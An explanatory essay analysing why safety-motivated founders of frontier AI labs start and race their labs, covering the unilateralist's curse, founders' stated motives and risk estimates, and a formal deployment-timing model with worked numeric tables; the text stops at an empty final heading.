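# Safety-motivated AI founders and the belief that one's own lab is safer than its rivals

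## The optimist-selection argument and the two kinds of optimism

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, now owned by Google, in London in 2010. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. Founders of all five have said publicly that AI more capable than humans could be extremely dangerous, and some have said it could cause human extinction. Safety-motivated founders are those who gave this danger as a main reason for starting a lab.

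Safety-motivated founders may be optimistic about how safe their own lab is compared with the others, which is narrower than optimism about AI in general. The common explanation of reckless technology, that the people who build it are the ones who fear it least, fits these founders badly as it stands.

### Why the least worried go first

Optimist selection is the tendency of risky projects to attract the people who most underestimate the risk. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this idea to AI. It argues that founders of bold start-ups tend to overrate their chances because people who do so are more likely to attempt hard problems. It also argues that people who understood the threat from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, did not start AI companies.

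The same result can arise without anybody being rash. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Each member wants only the common good and takes the step if it looks beneficial on balance. Nobody knows the step's true value, so each member relies on an estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. Because one favourable estimate is enough for the step to happen, the group in effect acts on its most favourable estimate and takes harmful steps too often. Bostrom and colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse.

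Suppose the step is harmful, and its true value lies one standard deviation of the error below zero. An actor goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time when errors follow a normal distribution. If p is the chance that one actor proceeds, the chance that at least one of N independent actors proceeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Five actors all hold back with probability 0.84⁵, or about 0.42, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. With ten actors the figure is 82%. Members of the larger group are no worse at judging the step, but there are more estimates, so the highest is likely to be further off.

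Honest error is enough to produce the curse, and wishful thinking makes it worse. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, treats optimism bias as a separate source of mistaken action. If every actor in the example above also overrates the step by half a standard deviation, a lone actor proceeds 31% of the time instead of 16%, and at least one of five proceeds 84% of the time.

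An actor who knows about the curse can correct for it by asking what the step would be worth given that everyone else has considered it and declined. Careful bidders at auctions make a similar correction, since the winner is often the person who overvalued the item. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for a case where the true values of possible steps are spread around zero with the same standard deviation as the errors. Two actors do best if each acts only when its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four actors the best threshold rises to a full standard deviation.

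Whether the curse matters in practice depends on whether something catches one person's mistake before it causes harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but pointed out that institutions often do this. For example, a researcher who advances a doubtful drug candidate does little damage, because later trials exist to catch side effects. Armstrong expected the curse to matter for rare extreme risks, in under-regulated fields and with new technologies, and placed future AI in all three groups. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even AI developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may then determine the outcome.

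*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support a rule against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues' own paper lends this some support, since it found it unclear whether history would have gone better if mavericks had deferred to their peers. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. The objection is serious for most kinds of initiative but weaker for a step that could end civilisation, because everyone who consults the record lives in a world where no past step did.

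### Founders who are not the least worried

If the simple form of the optimist-selection argument explained the frontier labs, their founders should give low odds of disaster. Some AI entrepreneurs do, including Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs. He considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate as below 0.01%.

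Others gave much higher figures. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Musk has given estimates as high as 20%. In an interview quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Legg put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." The worry has continued past the founding years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

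These numbers are high for the field. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, or 10% on one of the four wordings. The mean was higher, 14.4% on the version that *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites, because a minority gave very large numbers. Amodei's 25% and Musk's 20% exceed both. The comparison is rough, since "really, really badly" covers more than extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, whose range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. The estimates also date from years after most of the labs began, but they don't suggest that these founders worry less than the typical AI researcher.

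The founders do worry less than the most alarmed people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yudkowsky at over 95% and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. So a weaker form of optimist selection is still tenable, in which lab founders come from the middle of the range and never from the top. *Making Sense of the Death Race* holds roughly this view and says its authors spoke to many of the lab leaders beforehand. But it also treats starting a lab as evidence that the founder never grasped the danger, which makes the claim hard to refute.

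Even if the weaker form is right, it doesn't explain why a founder who sees a 1-in-5 risk would go ahead. Such a founder may be less worried than Yudkowsky, but structural engineers, by the same account, aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious failure over a bridge's first fifty years.

### Two beliefs that can come apart

Plain optimism is the belief that the chance of catastrophe is low whoever builds advanced AI. The comparative safety belief is that catastrophe is less likely if one's own lab leads than if a rival does, however high both risks are. A founder who thinks AI is very dangerous may still hold the comparative safety belief.

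A person can hold either belief without the other. Each pair of invented percentages in the table below gives a founder's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, first if their own lab leads and then if a rival does.

| | Believes own lab is safer | Believes own lab is no safer |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks the risk is low whoever leads** | Both beliefs: 0.5% and 2% | Plain optimism only: 1% and 1% |
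| **Thinks the risk is high whoever leads** | Comparative safety belief only: 20% and 35% | Neither belief: 25% and 25% |

The perceived safety gap is the risk a founder assigns to the rival's lab minus the risk they assign to their own. It is 15 percentage points for the worried founder who trusts their own lab, and 1.5 points for the relaxed one. The gap can't exceed the risk assigned to the rival, so only someone who thinks AI is dangerous can have a large one. Fear may therefore push a founder into the race, when one would expect it to keep them out. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this extra reason to move first the "saviour premium".

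Founders with neither belief can also have reasons to build. One reason is the size of the benefits. Amodei insists that he is the real optimist about AI, and Fortune (2025) traced this to his father's death in 2006 from an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years. Another reason is fatalism. Musk concluded that AI was coming anyway and preferred taking part to watching. Money and standing are also obvious reasons. *Making Sense of the Death Race* adds that some founders may not feel the danger they describe, in which case they belong in the table's upper row whatever number they give. A founder's high estimate of the risk therefore doesn't prove that they trust their own lab more than the others.

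The belief that one's own lab is safer than its rivals also contradicts an assumption Bostrom and colleagues make in describing the unilateralist's curse, that an action has the same value no matter who takes it. Tan uses the term more loosely, for labs that each rush because they trust only themselves.

The same arithmetic applies when groups estimate how much safer their own lab would be than its rivals. Suppose five groups make this estimate and none would in fact be safer. If errors are symmetric, each group has an even chance of thinking itself safer, and at least one of the five will think so 97% of the time. Entering the race may also add danger by making everyone move faster. If a group enters only when its estimated advantage exceeds that added danger, and the added danger equals one standard deviation of the error, at least one of the five enters 58% of the time, as in the original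 example. This version selects for groups that are optimistic about themselves, so it would apply equally to people who give the highest risk estimates in the field.

Optimists who simply think catastrophe is unlikely can all be right, but two rival labs cannot both be right that catastrophe is less likely with their own lab ahead than with the other. A founder who notices that competitors believe the same about their own labs therefore has some reason to discount the belief.

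### What "speeding up" can mean

Three questions need separate evidence:

- Do founders hold the comparative safety belief?
- Is it accurate?
- Does it speed up AI development as much as plain optimism would?

A founder can sincerely believe that their lab is safer than its rivals and be wrong. Even if they are right, the lab can raise the total risk if its presence speeds up its rivals enough.

"Speeding up" has at least four meanings:

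- **Entering:** someone starts a frontier lab that would not otherwise exist.
- **Deploying earlier:** a lab releases a system sooner than it would if it thought its rivals equally safe.
- **Spending less on safety:** a lab moves time, staff or computing power from safety work to making its models more capable.
- **Provoking rivals:** one lab's progress leads other labs to do any of these things.

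In Tan's model of deployment timing, believing that one's own lab is safer lowers the point at which deploying first looks worthwhile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will divert time and resources from safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a racer gives up some safety for competitive advantage and makes its opponents more likely to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence for this effect on opponents. Its exploratory results suggest that unsafe choices can spread as players retaliate or defend themselves.

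The two beliefs need not have the same effect on all four. A plain optimist sees most safety work as wasted money and can cut it without losing anything they value. A founder who thinks their lab is safer because it spends more on safety has a reason to keep spending, since cuts would remove the basis for that belief. That founder also has a stronger reason than the plain optimist to enter the race and stay ahead, because they see a rival's lead as dangerous. Such a lab could spend heavily on safety for years and still, by being at the frontier, push its competitors to spend less on it.

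## What the founders said when they started their labs

The most direct evidence of whether founders believed their own lab would be safer than its rivals is what they wrote around the time they started it. A lawsuit made public the emails in which OpenAI's founders discussed their motives, but DeepMind's founders wrote little for the public about the dangers of AI.

Founders have suggested that a new lab might make AI safer by taking the lead from a less careful company, setting an example, doing safety research that needs frontier models, or gaining a voice in policy. Taking the lead from another lab helps only if that lab is more dangerous, so founders who give this reason are relying on the belief that their own lab is safer. Safety research on frontier models could be worth doing even if every lab were equally careful.

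### DeepMind

Legg wrote about the danger in his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, before DeepMind existed. He ended it by comparing a superintelligent machine to absolute power, and argued that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. In June 2011, in written answers for LessWrong, a web forum whose members discuss AI risk, he gave his estimate of the extinction risk and ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

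In the same interview, Legg described a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody agreed on how a human-level AI would work, so nobody could say much reliable about how to make one safe. This is an early form of the research argument, since it implies that safety work has to wait until somebody gets closer to building such an AI. He did not claim that DeepMind would be safer than another company, and in 2010 hardly any other company was openly trying to build general AI.

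When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders negotiated for an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. They evidently cared who would control it, but they were trying to restrict Google rather than rival labs.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders saw Google as a rival from the beginning. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May he emailed Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made many of the founders' emails public.

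In his email, Altman combined the belief that AI would be built anyway with the belief that a new lab would be safer than Google, and together these make the case for starting one. He didn't explain what was wrong with Google, but he suggested putting the technology in the hands of a nonprofit, and in June he added that safety should be a first-class requirement.

Musk was more specific in February 2016, when he told his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress. He said it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because he thought its philosophy was to have one mind rule the world. He feared a concentration of power, which could happen even if DeepMind's AI worked exactly as its makers intended. A founder who considers that outcome a catastrophe can believe one lab is much safer than another even when their engineers are equally careful.

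The same distrust soon appeared inside OpenAI. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit arm, Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed partly to prevent a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, but objected that the structure Musk wanted would let Musk himself become the dictator. They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the talks.

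None of this appeared in the December 2015 announcement. The founders wrote there that human-level AI could do damage that was hard to imagine if people built or used it incorrectly. They said the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. A reader could infer that Google was not such an institution, but the founders did not say so. No such emails are public for the other labs, so a lab's announcement that doesn't mention rivals is weak evidence that its founders had none in mind.

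OpenAI's 2018 charter shows that a lab can believe it is safer than its rivals and still plan to give way to one of them. OpenAI promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would judge which projects qualified. The charter also justified staying at the frontier by arguing that policy advocacy without cutting-edge capabilities would not be enough.

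### Anthropic

Anthropic's announcement in May 2021 was mild by comparison. The company said it had raised $124 million to make AI systems more reliable, and it described the large models of the time as sometimes unpredictable, unreliable and opaque. The announcement didn't mention extinction or OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had just left.

Anthropic gave a fuller statement in March 2023 in *Core Views on AI Safety*. It wrote that it existed mainly to do safety research on frontier systems, which required an institution that could both work with large models and put safety first. This is mostly the research argument, though the part about putting safety first implies a comparison with other labs. Anthropic also declined to say how hard making advanced AI safe would be. It set out optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, and said that in the pessimistic one, where nobody could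 do it, its job would be to prove this and sound the alarm.

Former staff are more open about the comparison. Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) describes Anthropic's founding premise as the belief that the world would be better off if AGI came from people who deeply understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh also writes that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. He considers the premise sincere, but he joined in October 2024, so his account of the founding reflects what the company had come to believe about itself.

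Amodei has been blunter in recent years about OpenAI, the lab he left. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, summarised in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he cited distrust and dishonesty as reasons for leaving. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had accused him of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei vehemently denied, Fortune reported in August 2025. His denial is consistent with believing that Anthropic is safer than a given rival.

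### xAI and SSI

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and registered his company xAI the same month. In April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its AI to lie and that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had not taken AI safety seriously. He proposed an AI that seeks the truth above all as an alternative. He reasoned that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of it.

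At xAI's launch in July, Musk said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would build it, hopefully in a good way. The company's stated goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. This case for xAI being safer than its rivals depends on the goal its AI is supposed to have, so xAI could make it without spending more on testing than they do or releasing its models later.

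Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 amid disputes over how much priority to give safety, according to Fortune (2026). The previous summer, he and a colleague had warned on OpenAI's website that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. The short announcement of SSI in June 2024 contained no such warning. Its founders said they would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They named no competitor, but implicitly criticized other labs for having products to sell. They said their business model would insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure, and Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI would avoid a competitive rat race.

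The table sets the five records side by side.

| Lab | Danger | Rivals | How the lab would reduce danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepMind (2010)** | Legg in 2011: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction | Missing | Research that needs more advanced AI |
| **OpenAI (2015)** | Altman: probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Figure missing | Explicit in private emails, implied in public | Getting there before Google, and later a voice in policy |
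| **Anthropic (2021)** | Unreliable and opaque systems. Figure missing | Missing in 2021, implied in 2023 | Research on frontier models, and later example and policy |
| **xAI (2023)** | Musk would pause if he could. Figure missing at launch | Explicit: OpenAI and Google | An AI with safer goals than those of rivals |
| **SSI (2024)** | Missing from the announcement | Implied: labs under commercial pressure | Keeping safety research ahead of capabilities |

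Founders who were unhappy with an existing lab started all four of the later ones. OpenAI began as a safer alternative to Google and DeepMind, and former OpenAI leaders who wanted to improve on it then started Anthropic, xAI and SSI. Personal quarrels and ambition also played a part in these departures, so the pattern does not prove that safety was the deciding motive. It is consistent with several founders each believing that they would run a safer lab than their rivals.

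### Amodei's account of the race to the top

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November 2026, is the latest and most complete explanation of a lab's founding. In it, he describes how he came to start Anthropic. He entered the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research and was working on AI's risks by 2016, but still faced what he calls a haunting question about whether to work on AI at all.

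Amodei answered that the chance of disaster depends on what AI developers do and how societies govern them. He rejected the view, held by some people, that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Safeguards and testing determine whether criminals can use a model to build a biological weapon. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its makers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. Carefully built AI may also help defend against AI that others built carelessly. Amodei concluded that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero.

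It follows that a careful company could do some good by existing, but Amodei claims more than that. He writes that Anthropic could reduce the total risk from AI, including the risk from other companies' models, compared with a world in which it did not exist. He calls the process a race to the top and gives three routes by which it works:

- Other companies adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.
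- Responsible practices attract the best staff, which pushes other companies to match them.
- Detailed public analyses of risk help society to oversee the whole industry.

Amodei describes hiring most fully as a way for one company's practices to influence others. Many recruits join his company because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial competition also lowers standards, and presents the race to the top as a powerful counterweight.

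He then rejects a common reading of the strategy, in which a careful company hurries to finish a safe AI before careless companies finish an unsafe one. If we take him at his word, Anthropic was founded to change how its rivals behave rather than to displace them, and this does not require beating them.

If a race to the top worked perfectly, rivals would copy every good practice and the perceived safety gap between them and Anthropic would close. Anthropic would then have no safety reason to care which lab came first.

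But Amodei also gives a reason to lead that does not depend on any gap. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company because it can pull others upward with more force, though he concedes in the same sentence that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that a company can still pull others upward to some extent from behind. He does not estimate how much leading adds to the pull or to the field's speed. Amodei says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension but that its record supports the strategy, and that it has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

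Amodei also makes the displacement argument about countries, though he plays down the comparison between American companies. He calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He had made a similar point in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. A founder who fears a Chinese lead enough has a reason to hurry, whatever they think of rival American labs.

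In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's approach involves two races at once. Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead the "race to the top" on safety standards, and its rivals respond by joining both races. If the standards at the "top" are still far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, raising them that far does not justify intensifying the race towards superintelligence. He also suspects that job candidates' praise for Anthropic's practices is a less reliable signal than Amodei thinks, since candidates have a reason to offer it if they want to seem a good fit. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the LessWrong user CA23 (2026) rejects the strategy overall but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

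### Optimists compared with whom?

The weaker form of optimist selection may still apply, because founders who seem pessimistic compared with Huang or LeCun may be more optimistic than people who know as much about AI risk and refused to build AI.

The founders' public risk estimates are inconclusive. Amodei's 25% was the top of the 10% to 25% range he had given in 2023, and Musk's usual range is 10% to 20%. Hassabis has said only that the probability is above zero and not negligible. Altman and Sutskever have given no widely cited figures, though Altman said in early 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Altman, Sutskever, Hassabis, Legg and Amodei all signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

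Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks very small is better evidence for the optimistic reading. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he had already written that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail and called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to take this position, because the strategy is justified only if he believes that good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

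A 25% risk and a "very small" one are compatible if the 25% averages over good and bad choices. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% if developers and governments choose well and 50% if they do not. An overall risk of 25% then means a 52% chance that they choose well. On these invented numbers, Amodei would think people could keep the risk low but be pessimistic about whether they will.

Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two, if companies used it for safety work, could greatly reduce the danger. Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is less optimistic. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks international coordination is probably necessary.

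Soares is the obvious example of an informed person who refused to build. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and has worked in the field for over a decade, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares, 2026), posted on 19 November under the name So8res, he wrote that the leaders of AI companies acknowledge a sizeable chance of destroying humanity, then offer the excuse that they can't stop the train but can race more safely than the competition. Soares says he is not sure what the right thing to do in that position is. But he is sure that anyone who takes the job has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances, and he argues that Anthropic has not done so.

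Soares also criticises how Amodei answers questions about extinction. In September, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned and said that the people building AI did believe it. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, a claim Coxon disavowed almost immediately. The closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

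Soares is a committed opponent of building superintelligence, and a television interview is a poor place to explain conditional probabilities. Still, "not all that high" is hard to reconcile with a 1-in-4 chance of things going really badly, unless Amodei's estimate had fallen or he meant the risk if people choose well. His change of subject is also telling, since Cooper asked about the absolute risk and Amodei replied about which company the worry concerned.

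Some evidence goes against the idea that informed outsiders are simply more frightened. Paul Christiano led work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, at OpenAI until early 2021, and founded a nonprofit research centre while Amodei's group was starting Anthropic. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, within Amodei's range at the time. His concern has since become more urgent. Tom Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. But he was not fully an outsider, because he served for a time as a trustee of the body that helps govern Anthropic. Hubinger, whose estimate is also high, works at Anthropic and says the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

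Comparing the founders with people who refuse to build AI is also difficult because those who refuse are likely to be the ones who found the risk hardest to accept. The two groups would therefore differ somewhat whether or not the founders were mistaken.

The clearest disagreement is over how much care can achieve. Suppose everyone agrees that a careless lab has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. A founder who thinks careful work lowers this to 5% sees a difference of 35 percentage points between a careful lab and a careless one. A critic who thinks it lowers the risk only to 38% sees a difference of two points, and so has little reason to prefer one lab to another. Mowshowitz likewise argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic looks very good if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond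 those methods.

The alternative reading is partly right, and it explains how founders could come to see a large safety gap between their own lab and its rivals. The founders seem more hopeful than the people who refused to build, but they hope that safety work will succeed if somebody does it properly, a hope that plain optimists do not need. Anthropic's published views in 2023 still left open the possibility that safety work would fail, so its founders may not have been as confident when they started the lab as they were in 2026.

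### How far to trust a founding statement

Each founder needed to attract staff and investors, and so had reason to word the founding statement to appeal to them. Which parts of the statements could this explain?

Of the things the founders said, self-interest explains their fear of AI least well. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the leaders who warn about AI now gave the same warnings before they had companies. Legg's thesis and Altman's blog post support this. David Krueger, an AI researcher, similarly told Canadian members of parliament that worries about extinction are decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic, according to the record at openparliament.ca. Public statements may understate the fear. Coxon wrote that many executives choose their words in the press to sound sensible, and that he hears the same people express fear in private.

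Claims to be safer than other labs are more suspect because they can help a lab attract investors and staff. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent years funding work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first funding round. Such an investor would want to hear that this lab would take more care than the rest. The race to the top depends on job candidates hearing the same message. Ben Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively, which could be true even if the belief is sincere.

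Amodei's own account is also less reliable because he wrote it with hindsight, about six years after the events, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), Dave Karpf noted that the company was winning the race it warned about and was telling investors of a potential market of $30 trillion. The passages that don't flatter Anthropic, such as the concession that being ahead speeds up the field, therefore deserve the most weight.

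OpenAI's emails contain direct evidence that its founders shaped their public statements for effect. Before the launch in 2015, Musk urged the others to announce $1 billion in funding commitments, because a figure nearer $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, although OpenAI's name and launch announcement had suggested that it would stay open.

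Altman's email of May 2015 is much harder to explain as marketing. He had no lab, no staff and nothing yet to sell to the public, although he wanted Musk's support and knew that Musk distrusted Google. He had already concluded that the technology was dangerous and that nobody could stop it. His stated reason for building it was that somebody other than Google should build it first.

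## Formal models of how each belief changes the decision to race

The beliefs in Altman's May 2015 email gave him a reason to start a lab, and similar beliefs can also affect when a lab deploys its AI. Tan, a finance academic, published a model of that timing in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. The model covers the last step of a race, when a lab has an AGI and must choose whether to deploy it now or wait.

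### Why a shared catastrophe drops out

Tan's model has two players, each able to deploy an AGI. Four quantities decide what they do:

- **V** is the prize, meaning what a safe AGI is worth to whoever deploys it first.
- **I** is the cost of deploying.
- **D** is the loss each player suffers if an AGI causes a catastrophe, no matter who deployed it.
- **π** is the chance that a deployment is safe.

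In the simplest version, the first player to deploy takes the whole prize. That player pays I, gains V with probability π and loses D with probability 1 − π, so the average payoff from leading is:

πV − (1 − π)D − I

The player who waits pays nothing and gains nothing, but still loses D if the leader's AGI goes wrong. The average payoff from following is:

−(1 − π)D

A player prefers to lead when leading has a higher payoff than following. Both payoffs include the term −(1 − π)D, which cancels when we subtract one from the other, leaving πV − I. The player therefore deploys once V exceeds I/π.

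That threshold does not depend on D, the harm a catastrophe would cause. A player who comes to believe that a catastrophe would be ten times worse still deploys at the same point, because waiting does not protect them from it.

With no rival, the alternative to deploying is that nothing happens, which is worth zero. The player then deploys only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is positive, which means that V must exceed:

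[I + (1 − π)D]/π

Here a larger D does make the player more cautious. Tan compares this with nuclear deterrence, where a side that holds its fire survives, so the threat of greater destruction makes a first strike less attractive. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it grows as D grows. A player in this region deploys even though it expects to lose by deploying, because it expects to lose more by waiting.

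### The saviour premium

So far both players have agreed on a single π. Suppose instead that a founder puts the chance of safety at π_self if their own lab deploys and at π_rival if the other lab does. Leading now exposes the founder to a loss of (1 − π_self)D on average, and following to a loss of (1 − π_rival)D. These no longer cancel. Leading minus following comes to:

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

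The last term is the saviour premium. It equals the perceived safety gap multiplied by the size of the catastrophe. The founder moves first when V exceeds:

[I − D(π_self − π_rival)]/π_self

D appears in the formula again, but a larger D now favours deploying. The worse the founder expects a catastrophe to be, the more it seems worth giving up to keep the decision away from a less careful rival.

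Stafford, Trager and Dafoe described this motive before Tan named it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), they modelled races between states and noted that one state might deploy a risky technology early partly to prevent a rival from cutting corners with it. In their model, a hostile state that is slightly behind has the most reason to cut corners, since it can't win otherwise. The leading state can therefore expect its rival to be less safe without thinking itself more virtuous or skilled.

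Tan names Amodei, Musk and Altman as people who reason in this way. Musk fits best, since he presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Tan includes Amodei on the grounds that Anthropic wants to be at the frontier so that it can influence the industry's standards. This is the race-to-the-top argument, which is about influencing rivals rather than beating them. The Altman argument that Tan cites is mostly about democratic and authoritarian countries. Altman's 2015 email about Google is a closer match.

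### A worried founder and a plain optimist

The following numbers are invented, not taken from Tan's paper. Deploying reduces a player's payoff by 10, and a catastrophe reduces each player's payoff by 50, in the same units as the prize. A plain optimist thinks any lab's deployment has a 0.99 chance of being safe. A worried founder puts the chance at 0.9 for their own lab and 0.8 for the rival. A second worried founder puts it at 0.9 for both, which separates the effect of worry from the effect of believing one's own lab is safer. The last three columns give the value the prize must exceed for each of them to deploy.

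| | Safety of own lab and rival | No rival, D = 50 | Facing a rival, D = 50 | Facing a rival, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain optimist** | 0.99 and 0.99 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| **Worried founder who trusts own lab more** | 0.9 and 0.8 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 0 |
| **Worried founder who sees no gap** | 0.9 and 0.9 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

With no rival, the optimist deploys first, as the simple optimist-selection argument predicts, and both worried founders wait until the prize is worth 16.7. When a rival is about to deploy, the worried founder who trusts their own lab deploys once the prize is worth 5.6, well before the optimist, who waits until it is worth 10.1.

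The founder's threshold falls by 11.1 in total, and the two causes contribute equally. The founder who sees no gap also drops from 16.7 to 11.1, simply because a rival exists and waiting no longer prevents a catastrophe. The saviour premium accounts for the rest of the fall, from 11.1 to 5.6. (The equal split is a coincidence of these numbers.)

A small gap is enough to reverse the order. With D at 50, a founder who rates their own lab's safety at 0.9 acts as early as the optimist if they believe the rival is 1.8 percentage points less safe. That gap is far smaller than any difference in risk anyone could measure today.

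If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the premium rises to 10 and cancels the whole cost of deploying. The founder would then launch an AGI that was worth nothing to them, just to stop the rival from going first. With no rival, the same doubling would make the founder more cautious, raising the threshold from 16.7 to 22.2.

Tan's conclusion that the people most concerned about existential risk have the strongest incentive to race holds only for those who also think their own lab is safer. A founder who thinks both labs are equally safe has the same threshold for racing however large D is. A larger D makes a founder who thinks the rival is safer less willing to race. For example, a founder who rated the rival's safety at 0.9 and their own lab's at 0.8 would wait until the prize reached 18.8, or 25 if D doubled.

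A warning shot is a disaster serious enough to frighten people but small enough to survive. Tan concludes that if one convinces founders that D is larger, and each still thinks their own lab safer, they will deploy earlier. But a disaster could also change how safe founders think their own labs are. If it persuaded the worried founder that both labs had only a 0.7 chance of safety, the threshold would rise from 5.6 to 14.3.

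### How far the reversal depends on the assumptions

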